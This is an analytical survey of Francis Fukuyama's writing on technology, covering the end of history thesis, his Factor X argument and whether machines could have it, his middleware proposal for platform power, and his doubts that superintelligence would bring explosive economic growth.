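# Francis Fukuyama on AI risk, power and liberal democracy

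## Technology, human nature and the end of history

Francis Fukuyama (born 1952) is an American political scientist who writes on democracy, the state and the political effects of new technology. He studied classics at Cornell under the philosopher Allan Bloom, took a doctorate in political science at Harvard, and joined the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, in 1979. His essay "The End of History?", published in the journal *The National Interest* in summer 1989, made him famous, and he expanded it into a book in 1992. After posts at George Mason and Johns Hopkins, he moved to Stanford, where he directs the master's programme in international policy, as Sam Harris notes in their podcast conversation *The End of History, Revisited* (2026). He also has a column and podcast, "Frankly Fukuyama", at the online magazine Persuasion, and published a memoir, *In the Realm of the Last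 Man*, in 2026.

Fukuyama turned to artificial intelligence late in his career, and he approaches it with ideas he had developed for other subjects: the human wish for recognition, the control of public speech, the limits of intelligence, and the difficulty of delegating power. At first he dismissed the prospect of AI wiping out humanity as science fiction, but he later came to support regulation and a negotiated slowdown. His oldest idea, a claim about where political history is heading, already included an exception for technology.

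### The end of history thesis

Fukuyama sets out the argument in the introduction to *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), starting from a special sense of "history". Following Hegel and Marx, he means a single process in which human societies develop their basic principles and institutions, from tribes and slavery through monarchy and aristocracy to the modern state. This process could end if some form of society satisfied people's deepest longings, because they would then have no reason to replace it.

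Natural science gives history a direction because scientific knowledge accumulates and is not forgotten. A state that ignores new technology risks defeat by one that adopts it. Technology also determines what an economy can produce, so countries that want independence or wealth have to modernise in roughly the same way, with a central state, cities, mass education and markets. Fukuyama thinks this pressure pushes them towards capitalism, but not all the way to democracy. Meiji Japan and Bismarck's Germany combined advanced industry with authoritarian rule, and the United States became a democracy before it industrialised.

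To close the gap, Fukuyama adds a premise about psychology. Plato divided the soul into desire, reason and a third part, *thymos* or "spiritedness", which seeks recognition of one's worth. People feel anger when others rate them below that worth, and shame when they fall short of it themselves. Fukuyama calls the wish to be recognised as an equal isothymia, and the wish to be recognised as a superior megalothymia. Hegel had argued that the struggle for recognition drives history. In his account, it begins when two men fight to the death for prestige, until one gives in out of fear and becomes the other's slave. The slave gets no recognition, and the master gets it only from someone he does not regard as fully human, so it is worth little. Aristocratic societies therefore leave both sides dissatisfied. On this view, the French and American revolutions solved the problem by having all citizens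 recognise one another as equals, with the state confirming their status through rights.

Fukuyama concludes that liberal democracy, meaning elected government limited by law and individual rights, satisfies both desire and thymos, and that no rival does. He grants that existing democracies contain much injustice, but attributes it to a failure to fully apply the principles of liberty and equality, which he thinks nobody can improve on. His argument depends on thymos because, he writes, people with only desire and reason would be content in market-oriented authoritarian states such as Franco's Spain.

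Fukuyama claimed that no better political system remains to be discovered, which is compatible with wars, coups and relapses into dictatorship. Many readers took him to mean that events would stop, and cited the Tiananmen crackdown or Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as refutations. In his 2006 afterword, *After the "end of history"*, he corrects a second misreading, that he was celebrating American power. He thinks the European Union embodies the end of history better than the United States does. He also calls his view only weakly deterministic, because leaders and voters can still alter the broad trend towards democracy.

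Fukuyama's thesis describes a trend that allows for many reversals, which makes it hard to refute, but he has named a condition that would falsify it. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, the podcaster Joseph Walker asked him what China would have to do to prove the thesis wrong. Fukuyama answered that it would fail if, in another fifty years, China were the leading power and everybody wanted to emulate it. He added that the world was "halfway there", because of American democracy's failures as well as China's success. The Jolly Swagman Podcast's listing (2025) gives the episode's release date as 31 July 2025. The recording is probably older, since Fukuyama predicts in it that Donald Trump will drop Elon Musk, and the two men fell out publicly that June.

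The thesis also has an internal difficulty, because equal recognition satisfies isothymia but it is unclear what it does for people who want to be superior. Harvey Mansfield, a political philosopher who had taught Fukuyama at Harvard, raised a version of this problem in The National Interest's *Responses to Fukuyama*. He accused Fukuyama of treating liberal democracy as the perfect life while agreeing with Nietzsche that it ends in the "last man", a comfortable creature without higher aims. Fukuyama partly concedes the point. He told Walker that people whose lives are too peaceful will create struggle for its own sake, so Hegel was right to expect wars even at the end of history.

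### The exception for technology

Ten years after the first essay, Fukuyama wrote in "Second Thoughts" that his critics had missed the real weakness in his argument. The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again*, a digest of the essay and the replies to it, reports that science had changed his mind about liberal democracy, though Russia's stalled reforms and the Asian economic crisis had not. History could not end, he wrote, "as long as modern natural science has no end". He expected genetic engineering to produce a new type of human being within a few generations, perhaps a less violent one, which the radical ideologies of the past had failed to do. Human history would then end and a posthuman history would begin. He saw the wide use of Ritalin and Prozac as an early sign of this change.

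This objection is more fundamental than the usual ones because it follows from his own premises. In his thesis, science drives history forward and human nature is the standard for judging where it should stop. If science can change human nature, the standard changes too, and a system that suited the old nature may not suit the new one. Fukuyama told Walker that he takes the danger seriously because drugs and gene editing might succeed in making people compliant. Earlier regimes tried to do this with labour camps and propaganda, but failed because human nature resisted.

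The biologist E. O. Wilson, replying to Fukuyama in 1999, expected instead that a moral argument would hold people back from anything beyond gene therapy and minor enhancement. The record so far fits his forecast better than Fukuyama's, although a quarter of a century is well short of a few generations. Walker counted only three children born from edited embryos, all in China, in 2018 and 2019. Fukuyama still expects more, because he thinks the path is so obvious for "somebody with a lot of money and ambition".

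Walker had read the exception as covering technology that alters human nature. Fukuyama corrected him, saying that technology in general drives history and that history cannot end unless technological development does. He gave two examples unrelated to genetics. Nineteenth-century industry needed large-scale production, which concentrated power and strengthened central government. The Internet dispersed information so thoroughly that it destroyed the shared facts that democracies rely on.

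He presents this as what he had meant all along, which is only partly right. The sentence about natural science is general enough to support him, and in the 2006 afterword he counts nuclear terrorism and climate change among the technological threats to his thesis. But the dangers he described in 1999 were biological, and in the preface to *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), quoted in Christianity Today, he treats the information revolution as benign. He also told Walker that in the 1990s he had thought biotechnology likely to be more consequential than the Internet, which turned out far more disruptive than he had imagined. The general version therefore looks like a revision he made in response to the Internet. It covers AI, since a machine can upset a political order without altering anyone's genome. It also weakens the original thesis considerably, because a claim that no better system will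 appear *unless* technology changes is of little use for predicting a century in which technology changes all the time.

How bad such changes are depends on whether societies recover from them. Fukuyama had studied one case in *The Great Disruption* (1999), which covers the move from industrial to information society. He accepts the common view that an information economy brings more freedom and equality and weakens rigid hierarchies. But he points out that the shift began well before the Internet, and that social order deteriorated across most of the industrialised world from roughly the mid-1960s to the early 1990s. Crime and divorce rose. One in three American children and more than half of Scandinavian children were born to unmarried parents. In the late 1950s, a majority of Americans and Europeans had expressed confidence in their governments and fellow citizens; by the early 1990s,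 only a small minority did.

Fukuyama argues that the new economy helped to cause this. Mental work replaced physical work and drew millions of women into paid jobs, which undermined the understandings that the older family rested on. The pill and longer lives made reproduction a smaller part of life. The individualism that produced innovation in markets and laboratories also spread to families and neighbourhoods, where it weakened authority. The evidence in his opening chapter is mostly that many indicators moved together in many countries, and he admits that the full story is more complex. A reviewer for the Los Angeles Times (1999) wrote that his account of the family ignores how keenly women wanted to escape their vulnerability to nature and to men. If that is right, part of what he counts as breakdown was people leaving arrangements that had served them badly.

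The second half of his case is more hopeful. He argues that people are social and rational by nature, so they make new rules when old ones fail. Britain and America went through a similar disorder from the end of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth. Americans in 1830 drank perhaps three times as much per head as in the 1990s. Almost every indicator then improved until 1900, and by the late 1990s crime and divorce were falling again. He thinks political institutions advance over the long run, while social norms move in cycles and have to catch up with technology.

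This optimism depends on human nature staying as it is, because it supplies the drive to rebuild norms, and on societies having time to rebuild them. "Second Thoughts" had just cast doubt on whether human nature would stay the same. The disorder in Fukuyama's own cases lasted about fifty years in one and about thirty in the other. He told Walker that general-purpose AI is "really, really big", and that the lag between technology and institutions will be larger this time because the technology moves so much faster. He declined to predict more than that because, he said, Thomas Edison could have foreseen almost none of the uses of electricity.

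### Factor X and the posthuman

*Our Posthuman Future* (2002), excerpted at length in Walker's *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future', by Francis Fukuyama*, supplies the moral argument behind the exception. Fukuyama reasons that rights could come from God, human law and custom, or nature. People will not agree about God, and law and custom vary from place to place, so they cannot establish a universal right, which leaves human nature. The standard objection is that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Fukuyama answers, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, that wants, needs, happiness and health connect the two, and that people must decide through rational discussion of human ends which parts of our nature deserve protection.

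He argues that if all people have equal rights, they must share some quality that makes them equal. He calls this quality Factor X, and it is what remains when accidental traits such as race, sex, culture, talent and wealth are set aside. In his view, Factor X is reason, language, moral choice, emotion, consciousness and other traits combined in a human whole, rather than any one of them, and every member of the species has the genetic endowment to become such a whole.

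Following Nietzsche, Fukuyama argues that once people accept a continuum between human and nonhuman, they will accept gradations among humans too, and hierarchy will return. He made the argument for a general audience in *Transhumanism* (2004), written while he served on the President's Council on Bioethics. *Foreign Policy* had asked several writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, and he chose transhumanism, the movement that wants to free people from their biological limits. He thought it might harm equality first. Enhanced people could claim greater rights than those left behind, others would feel forced to follow them, and most citizens of poor countries would have no chance to. In the same essay Fukuyama also argues, without relying on Factor X, that our good traits depend on our bad ones. Without aggression we could not defend ourselves, and without jealousy there would be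 no love. Changing one trait would therefore change others, with results that nobody can foresee.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford and a defender of transhumanism, replied to the argument about equality. In his own *Transhumanism* (2004) he found three premises in it:

1. There is a unique human essence.
2. Only beings with that essence have intrinsic value and deserve equal rights.
3. Enhancement would eliminate the essence.

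Bostrom doubts the first premise but concentrates on the other two. If a visitor from space had consciousness and moral agency like ours, he argues, we surely would not deny her moral status for lack of a human essence. Defining the essence broadly, as the capacity for moral agency, would save the second premise, because the visitor would then have it. But the third premise would fail, because a better memory or a longer life does not take away anyone's moral agency.

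*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) extends the reply. Bostrom separates dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, which people have to very different degrees. He argues that posthumans could have both, and thinks Fukuyama assumes the moral circle has a fixed size, so that admitting new beings must push others out. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people, and Bostrom sees no reason they could not extend it to others, "flesh or silicon", without loss to those who already have it.

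The second premise seems to be the weakest part of Fukuyama's argument, and his later remarks undercut it. When Walker asked whether Neanderthals would have had rights, he said that people would want to protect creatures who feel pain and suffer when they lose their babies, even if they denied them the vote. He thinks of dogs in a similar way. He also observed that children cannot vote and that people with severe Alzheimer's cannot drive or make independent decisions. Liberal democracies thus already accept that different rights depend on different capacities. Basing rights on genetic endowment does include infants, but it is hard to see why a genome should matter morally apart from the capacities it normally produces.

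Bostrom's history supports his case less than he supposes, though. Women and black Americans won equal status largely because the supposed differences in capacity turned out to be false or irrelevant, whereas enhanced people would be designed to differ. Fukuyama told Walker that he does not much expect anyone to breed a race of slaves. He thinks elites are more likely to separate themselves genetically, as they already do by education and status. He cited medieval aristocrats, whose better nutrition made them taller than the poor and, he said, more mentally developed, and whose visible advantage reinforced the belief in rank. This prediction is about what people will come to believe, so it can be true even if Factor X is a confused idea. Bostrom accepts that discrimination and unequal access could become serious problems, and he wants enhancement to be as widely available and affordable as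 possible. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether democracies would spread the technology before the rich used it to get further ahead, and neither has much evidence.

### Could a machine have Factor X?

*Our Posthuman Future* devotes only a few pages to AI. In the extracts that Walker reproduces, Fukuyama expects machines to come very close to human intelligence, but he cannot see how they would acquire emotions. This excludes them from human dignity, since he holds that the full range of human emotions matters to dignity at least as much as reason or moral choice. In his view, emotions give us our purposes and fears, and so our values.

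He has the same complaint about the Turing test in the book and in the interview. The test asks whether a machine's conversation is distinguishable from a person's. Fukuyama takes its defenders to infer that a machine which matches us on the outside must match us on the inside, and he told Walker that he had always found this ridiculous. By that standard, he said, artificial human beings already exist, because chatbots are in many respects indistinguishable from a human interlocutor. (Alan Turing proposed the test as a stand-in for the question whether machines can think, which is narrower than whether they are human, so the complaint applies better to some of his followers.)

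Walker then asked whether an AI would need thymos before Fukuyama would grant it liberal rights. Fukuyama answered by discussing anger, an expression of thymos. He said a programmer could make a machine replicate angry behaviour, but that would not mean it felt anger or acted out of anger. In an example he borrowed from Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*, a person who touches a flame feels pain and pulls away. A robot with a heat sensor can pull its hand away just as fast without feeling anything, so the behaviour cannot prove that it feels pain.

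This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it supports only doubt about machine feeling. In 2002 Fukuyama wrote that a machine would "obviously" lack subjective awareness. By the time of the interview he called the matter an open question and said he had no idea how anyone would find out, which fits his argument better. He is less cautious about his dog, whose inner life he infers from the fact that she dreams, makes eye contact and gets angry. He denies that this is simply anthropomorphism. This raises the question of why behaviour should count as evidence of feeling in a dog but not in a chatbot. A defender could answer that dogs share our evolutionary history and have brains like ours, whereas a chatbot learned its emotional vocabulary by imitating human text. That seems reasonable, but it would move the test from behaviour to origins, and Fukuyama does not develop this answer.

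Walker's best objection is that machines might demand political rights and get them, whether or not they are conscious, if enough people believe they are. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that one of the company's early language models was conscious, and later models will be far more persuasive. Fukuyama replied "maybe" twice and did not elaborate. In his view, traditions such as Shinto, in which even desks and computer chips can have spirits, draw no sharp line between humans and other things. When Walker asked whether Asian countries might therefore be the first to grant such rights, Fukuyama gave a similar answer.

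The objection deserves a fuller answer than "maybe", because Fukuyama's political theory is about recognition, which people give. On his account, a citizen's dignity becomes politically real when other citizens acknowledge it and the state grants rights. Neither the citizens nor the state must first check for Factor X. He also told Walker that liberal democracy could not survive if people accepted that there are different categories of human beings, so here too the outcome depends on what people believe. A public that wrongly credited machines with feelings could therefore change who counts as human just as surely as a genetic engineer could. Fukuyama's arguments about the Turing test may show that such a public would be mistaken, but they give no reason to expect that it would be persuaded.

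## Private control of public speech and the middleware proposal

What the public believes depends partly on what it gets to read, a problem Fukuyama worked on before he wrote much about AI. In January 2020 Stanford's Program on Democracy and the Internet convened a group of scholars, led by Fukuyama, to study the size and power of the large technology companies. They published their findings that November as the *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. The group began by studying antitrust law, he recalled in a panel discussion that Hendrix (2021) published as *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*, but its members came to think that the companies' political power was the bigger problem.

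### Platform power as a political danger

Platform power is the ability of a few companies to decide which political speech large audiences see. Fukuyama had Facebook, Google and Twitter in mind. He told ProMarket (2020) that Twitter had the smallest reach of the three but was "much more political". Each company uses software to choose what appears in a feed or at the top of search results, and users cannot inspect that software.

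In *How to Save Democracy From Technology* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2021), Fukuyama and his co-authors concede that the economic case against the large internet platforms is uncertain. People value free search and email, even though they give up privacy to use them. Facebook's purchase of Instagram may have removed a future rival or rescued a firm that would have failed alone. Their political case does not depend on settling these questions. Rupert Murdoch's ownership of Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* gives him influence, but his readers know whose paper they are reading, and a liberal can watch MSNBC instead. If Murdoch owned Facebook, he could adjust the ranking without anyone noticing, and users might have no comparable place to share news with friends. They add that an owner could use private data to blackmail an official, or pass it to a politicised Justice Department.

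The group compared this power to a loaded weapon lying on a table. The people at the table now will probably not fire it, but someone worse may sit down later. Fukuyama summarized the group's work in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2021), where he connects the image to James Madison's constitutional principle of dividing power so that citizens would not have to trust the character of whoever held it. Madison was thinking of the state, but Fukuyama argues that private power also needs a check, from either government or competition, because voters cannot remove a company's chief executive.

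Fukuyama treats false content as a separate matter. Tens of millions of Americans believed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, and Fukuyama thinks their opponents have to persuade them, because silencing them would be wrong and impossible. He also grants that the platforms had so far seen no advantage in deliberately manipulating elections. His argument therefore concerns what a platform's owner could do, and it would be stronger with an estimate of how many votes an adjustment to ranking can change.

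### Four remedies he rejects

Fukuyama objects to the obvious remedy, breaking up the companies, because the cases would take years or decades and network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join it) would let one "baby Facebook" grow to the size of its parent. He has not been consistent about this, since he told ProMarket that splitting Facebook and Google into twelve companies would solve the problem if it were politically possible. He also opposes widening antitrust law to cover political harms, pointing out that the first Trump administration had already used the law against carmakers that accepted California's emission standards, apparently to punish enemies.

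State regulation of speech works better in countries with more consensus. Germany fines platforms heavily if they leave up illegal content for more than a day after a complaint. The Fairness Doctrine in the United States required broadcasters to present opposing views, but Republicans attacked it as biased and the regulator dropped it in 1987. Fukuyama asks whether a modern version would force the media to give balanced coverage to the claim that Democrats stole the 2020 election.

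Data portability would let users take their data to a competitor, as they can take a phone number to a new carrier. But the valuable data is the record of clicks, likes and searches, which differs on every platform and whose ownership is unclear. Nobody knows how to turn a history of Google searches into something a new social network could use. Privacy law, the fourth remedy, could stop a company from using data gathered in one market to dominate another. Fukuyama supports a national privacy law for other reasons, but Facebook and Google already hold so much data that limits on future collection might protect them from newcomers.

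### How middleware would work

The group instead proposed middleware, independent software that users choose to rank, label or filter what a platform shows them.

1. The platform opens its application programming interface (API), the connection through which outside software can exchange data with it. Congress would probably have to require this.
2. A provider assesses the content. It might add a label such as "unverified", move an item up or down, or hide it. The provider has to disclose how its product works and meet minimum standards.
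3. The user picks a provider when opening an account, much as people pick a web browser, and could combine several.
4. The platform shares the advertising revenue from each visit with the provider, under government supervision.

Suppose a Facebook user's feed contains a newspaper report that a court has rejected a claim of election fraud, a senator's post repeating the claim, and a cousin's private post about vaccines. Facebook has already removed pornography and incitement to violence. If the user has chosen a middleware provider run by a journalism school, the newspaper report comes first and the senator's post appears lower, labeled "unverified". If the user switches to a provider run by Trump supporters, the senator's post comes first and the report appears far down the page, labeled "misleading". The cousin's post looks the same under both providers because Fukuyama would not let them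 see what friends share privately.

That is a fairly strong version. In a stronger one, the provider would take over the whole interface and Facebook would only transmit data. In the weakest, Facebook would keep its own ordering and the two providers would change only the labels. Fukuyama told Capitalisn't, in *Francis Fukuyama's Proposal to Rein in Big Tech*, that he preferred something in between, with "knobs and dials" that users could adjust.

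Fukuyama himself gives the example of a Trump-supporting provider, and he accepts that middleware would reinforce filter bubbles. He replies that extremists already move when a platform expels them, as followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory moved from Facebook and Twitter to 4chan and then 8chan. In his view, they endanger democracy mainly when a large platform carries their views to people who never looked for them. He told ProMarket that with middleware, conspiracy theories would hopefully stay in a "very small dark corner of the internet". This is hard to reconcile with his estimate that perhaps a third of American voters believed the 2020 election was fraudulent. A provider serving even half of them would have a larger audience than any newspaper.

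### The 2021 exchange

The *Journal of Democracy* published four replies in July 2021, along with Fukuyama's response. Robert Faris and Joan Donovan, both then at Harvard, thought he had underestimated the people who deliberately exploit open platforms to spread lies and harass minorities. According to Reisman's (2021) summary of their essay in *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media*, they liked the idea of user choice and suggested hiring thousands of librarians to run it, but feared that "fragmentation by design" would deepen polarisation. They also said that he sided with conservatives. In his contribution to *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2021) called toxic content the central threat to American democracy, but denied that public or private power could legitimately suppress it. He had been happy to see Twitter and Facebook remove Trump after the attack on the Capitol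 in January 2021 but, like Angela Merkel and the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, he was troubled that they had the power to do so.

Nathalie Maréchal, of the research group Ranking Digital Rights, blamed targeted advertising. She argued in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021) that middleware "merely displaces the perverse incentives" of that business, and that privacy law should reform it directly. Fukuyama answered that privacy rules would leave the power to amplify or suppress messages intact. That is a fair reply to her remedy, but it doesn't answer her objection, because a middleware provider paid from advertising revenue would also earn more by keeping people scrolling. The Trump-supporting service and the journalism school would both have a reason to favour whatever holds attention.

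Ghosh and Srinivasan (2021) argued in *The Future of Platform Power* that the root of the problem was the companies' economic power over consumers, and that it called for rules on privacy, algorithmic transparency and competition together. They also wanted action against hate speech on small platforms. Fukuyama could not see how that was compatible with the First Amendment, which protects even false and hateful speech from government suppression unless it incites violence or crime.

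Daphne Keller, a Stanford lawyer formerly at Google, supported middleware, partly because it avoids that constitutional obstacle. The practical problems she raised have proved more damaging than the other critics' objections of principle. Keller (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, listed four:

- **Technology.** Outside firms would have to process huge volumes of platform data at a distance, as fast as the platform does. Fukuyama did not know whether small providers could use AI to do it.
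- **Revenue.** Without profits few providers would appear. Fukuyama again proposed making the platforms share their advertising income.
- **Moderation costs.** Facebook employed tens of thousands of moderators, and a small provider could not pay separate experts to explain Kurdish slang or the political meaning of shirt colours in Thailand. Fukuyama's answer was to leave non-political moderation with the platforms.
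- **Friends' privacy.** A provider that cannot see private posts might miss content from more than 80 per cent of Facebook users. One that can see them receives data from people who never agreed, which is how the Cambridge Analytica scandal happened. Fukuyama admitted he had no clear solution for Facebook, though he thought the problem smaller on Twitter and Google.

Language models have since made the first and third problems easier to solve, because a small firm can rent one that reads and sorts posts in many languages. Keller suggested that providers could save money by sharing a database of background information, but warned that they might end up sharing the big platforms' judgements too. Similarly, if most providers rent the same few models, users could get much the same judgements whichever provider they choose.

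Precedents for middleware were discouraging. The Internet Content Rating Association tried in the early 2000s to let people filter the web through churches, charities and other trusted groups, but the groups never took up the work, which was hard and unpaid. Power Ventures combined feeds from several networks in one interface until a lawsuit by Facebook forced it to close.

By the time of his response, Fukuyama had concluded that only the lighter version of middleware, which adds to the platform's own feed, was politically feasible. This was a large retreat, since he had told ProMarket that labels alone might be too weak, and the *Foreign Affairs* article had warned that providers with too little control would fail to curb the platforms. A platform that orders the feed still decides what most people see. Labels also cannot restore what a platform has deleted. Fukuyama raised this problem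 without solving it, citing reports that platforms had removed criticism of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi.

### Musk buys Twitter

In the ProMarket interview of December 2020, Fukuyama warned that a conservative media empire might one day buy Twitter. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 for $44 billion. Fukuyama (2023) published the column *Why Middleware Is the Only Solution to Platform Power* the following March, and he returned to the subject in Persuasion's *Elon Musk and the Decline of Western Civilization* in the weeks before Trump's second inauguration. There he compares Musk to Silvio Berlusconi, who used his media companies to win office in Italy and then used office to protect his businesses. Fukuyama argues that Musk was buying political influence, and sees this as the use of platform power he had warned about. Musk turned a platform slightly left of centre into a "MAGA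 megaphone", gave $250 million to Trump's campaign and received a government role.

Musk's purchase of Twitter confirms Fukuyama's main point, that a rule which depends on the current owner's good intentions will fail when the owner changes. It is weaker evidence that platforms swing elections. Fukuyama thinks Musk's posts and money together "did a lot" to elect Trump, but he does not separate their effects, and no change to Twitter's feed would have stopped the donation.

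Middleware would have helped only in its strong form. If the law had given ranking to outside providers before the sale, Musk could not have pushed his own opinions to users who had chosen someone else's ranking. He would have kept his followers, the users who never changed the default, and the power to suspend accounts. The lighter version would only have put labels under his posts. A voluntary arrangement would not have protected users, because a new owner could cancel it. Even before Musk bought it, Twitter had cut off outside apps that could have served as middleware, as Maréchal noted on the 2021 panel.

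Fukuyama guessed in 2020 that a middleware scheme might start to take shape within four years, but Musk took over Twitter in less than two. Middleware has since become harder to achieve politically. It needs a law and, in the group's plan, a specialised digital agency. Fukuyama told ProMarket that the group would have dropped the idea if Trump had won in 2020, because he would have turned such an agency into a tool of the executive. Trump is now in his second term. Fukuyama still calls middleware the only feasible way to reduce the platforms' power, though he admits that Musk's influence blocks reform.

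The remaining option is to build middleware where no law is needed. Fukuyama's group had a prototype Chrome extension in 2021, and the company NewsGuard already sold an extension that rates the credibility of news sites. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, a later Foundation for American Innovation paper that Fukuyama co-wrote after an expert meeting in April 2024, points to newer networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky, and to Meta's Threads, which has begun to connect with them. Their design lets different services exchange posts and gives communities their own moderation tools, so a middleware provider does not have to fight the owner for access. These examples show that middleware can work technically, but they do little about platform power as Fukuyama defines it, because people who stay on the dominant platforms still see what the owners choose.

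### The loss of shared facts

Fukuyama defended liberalism against critics on the left and right in *Liberalism and Its Discontents* (2022). In later columns he has looked for what turned so many voters against it, and he increasingly blames technology. *It's the Internet, Dummy!*, a column on Renée DiResta's book *Invisible Rulers*, argues that online algorithms radicalise people far more than Fox News does. Fukuyama had previously counted the internet as one cause of populism among many, but in *It's the Internet, Stupid* (2025) he ranks it first.

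Fukuyama accepts that nine common explanations for populism all play some part, but he finds that only the internet explains why it rose in so many countries in the 2010s. Racial resentment matters in America, but Poland is one of the most ethnically uniform countries in the world and a populist party governed it for eight years. Inflation was worse in the 1970s, and human nature has not changed. The internet was new, and he thinks it also explains why today's populists are so drawn to conspiracy theories. It removed the editors, publishers and broadcasters who used to filter information, and likes and shares became the test of truth. DiResta gives the example of a prominent yoga teacher who endorsed QAnon, after which a recommendation algorithm began offering conspiracy theories to other yoga enthusiasts.

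The timing argument has some force, but ruling out the other causes one by one shows only that none is enough alone, and several together might be. Fukuyama also tests the causes unevenly. He discounts racial resentment because populism won in a country without America's racial divisions, yet he does not ask why populists did badly in some countries where everyone was online. Comparing places that got fast internet or social media at different times would be a better test than elimination.

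The column is also hard to reconcile with the middleware proposal. In 2020 Fukuyama complained that too few companies controlled what people saw, while in 2025 he regrets that nobody filters it any more. Both can be true, since a platform can pick what spreads regardless of whether it is true, but the remedies conflict. Giving users more choice of filters weakens the platform's owner but also makes a common set of facts less likely. A coalition of universities could certify reliable websites, as he has proposed, but the people he worries about most would not choose to use it. On the 2021 panel he discussed the trusted public broadcasters that supply shared facts in much of northern Europe. He considered them another loaded gun, because populist governments in Hungary and Poland had captured theirs.

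The AI in this account is the recommendation system. The column doesn't mention deepfakes, the realistic fake images, audio and video made with generative AI, so any view of them has to be inferred from Fukuyama's wider argument. He has always treated the spread of a falsehood as more dangerous than its existence. On that view, easily made fakes add to lies that were already plentiful, and a faked video matters in an election only if it reaches voters whom cruder lies would have missed or failed to convince. Counting deepfakes cannot establish whether that happens. They may do more harm by giving people an excuse to dismiss genuine recordings, which would suit a movement whose essence, he says, is the belief that the evidence around us is fake.

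### Authoritarian states and Chinese AI

Fukuyama told CIPE, in *Francis Fukuyama on the Future of Technology and Democracy*, that digital technology "can hurt democracy or it can help it", depending on who uses it. China is one of his examples. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Western policymakers often argued that internet access would help open the country up.

Fukuyama has written more about governments controlling speech through private companies than about surveillance, but the two are closely related. The records a platform uses to personalise a feed also show what a person reads and who their friends are, and his worry about Facebook working with a politicised Justice Department concerns surveillance in a democracy. An authoritarian government has fewer courts and rival parties to stop it. Middleware would be of little use under such a government, since a state that can order a platform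 to hand over data can give the same order to a middleware provider.

Walker asked Fukuyama whether AI would advance or set back liberal democracy in China. Walker said it might give the regime better tools for propaganda and surveillance. Alternatively, as the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested, language models might carry American ways of thinking into China, since even the best Chinese models, such as DeepSeek, reportedly drew heavily on OpenAI's. Fukuyama said this was the kind of question he could not answer, but he was "not hopeful" that hidden biases in exported models would undermine the system. He argued that models reflect the cultural habits of the texts they are trained on, so those trained on Chinese material will not have a Western bias.

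His conclusion is probably right, though his reason does not fully answer Cowen's point that Chinese developers had built on American models as well as Chinese texts. A better reason is that developers can change a model's political answers after its initial training, and a government can require them to. Some American habits of thought may remain in a model's advice about work or family life, but the Communist Party will look most closely at answers about the Party itself.

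## The limits of intelligence in economies, governments and work

Fukuyama fears what technology companies can do to politics, but he doubts their promises for the economy. Some AI enthusiasts expect superintelligence, or AI smarter than people, to raise growth in rich countries to 10, 15 or 20 per cent a year, when 2 or 3 per cent now counts as substantial. Fukuyama explained why he expects less in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, a Persuasion column of 8 October 2025.

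### Why intelligence is not the binding constraint

Fukuyama says he cannot judge whether superintelligence is possible, so he assumes that it is. The rest of his case runs as follows:

1. Growth has a binding constraint, an input so scarce that adding more of anything else achieves little.
2. Intelligence is not that input, because humanity already has more of it than at any earlier time.
3. The constraint lies in turning ideas into physical objects and working services. Natural resources, the slow trial and error of design, and politics all limit this.
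4. More intelligence will therefore bring large productivity gains, but probably not explosive growth.

The weakest part of Fukuyama's argument is the claim that intelligence is not scarce. Humanity has more brainpower than ever, but it is also richer than ever, so the comparison doesn't show that more intelligence no longer helps. Faster, Please!'s *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* defends the opposite view, that technological progress drives long-run growth. Its example is the shipping container, a simple idea that let the same dockworkers move far more cargo. But containers took years to spread because unions resisted them and ports had to rebuild, so the example also illustrates Fukuyama's point.

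He overstates his case on design as well. He writes that no amount of superintelligence could simulate how material objects behave in the real world, so builders will always have to try things, fail and adjust. Yet in the same column he praises AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which are material objects. AlphaFold saved biologists a lot of laboratory work, though they still need laboratories. AI probably shortens trial and error much more in some fields than in others.

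Fukuyama's best example is drinking water. At a briefing he attended, an OpenAI engineer said AI would bring clean water to every village in the developing world. Fukuyama, who teaches cases on South Asian water supply, separates finding a problem, devising a solution and carrying it out. Engineers already know what a good municipal system looks like, so the first two steps are largely done. But residents do not want to pay more, unionised workers fear automation, businesses do not want their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many cities, armed "water mafias" buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama told Yascha Mounk, the political scientist who founded Persuasion, that in Dhaka the government is too weak to enforce the law against them. "How is a smart machine going to solve that particular problem?" he asked in their August 2026 conversation,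 which Mounk published as *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*.

Fukuyama's argument is strong where the obstacle is force or a real conflict of interest, but much weaker where it is complexity. He writes that a city lacks "an implementation plan", but an intelligent machine might produce one. It could work out a tariff that poor households can afford, price a settlement for the workers, and schedule the digging so that no street closes for long. It could not disarm a gang or make a minister want to disarm one. Fukuyama does not separate these two kinds of obstacle or estimate how much of the failure comes from each.

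### Growth and materials

Fukuyama's argument about resources depends on compound growth. An economy growing at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, about 35 years at 2 per cent and 7.3 years at 10 per cent. After 35 years, output would be twice as large at 2 per cent growth and 28 times as large at 10 per cent. In a September 2026 column Fukuyama used these doubling times to argue that material inputs would have to double just as often. He had written in 2025 that at 10 per cent growth China, America and Europe would soon run out of farmland, water, energy "and almost everything else".

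The historical record supports a milder version of Fukuyama's rule. The UN Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook* (2024) found that the world's use of materials had roughly tripled in fifty years, while world output more than quadrupled. At that ratio, doubling output takes about 70 per cent more material. After 35 years of 10 per cent growth, the world would need about thirteen times today's materials, which is still alarming but well below the 28 times that Fukuyama's rule implies.

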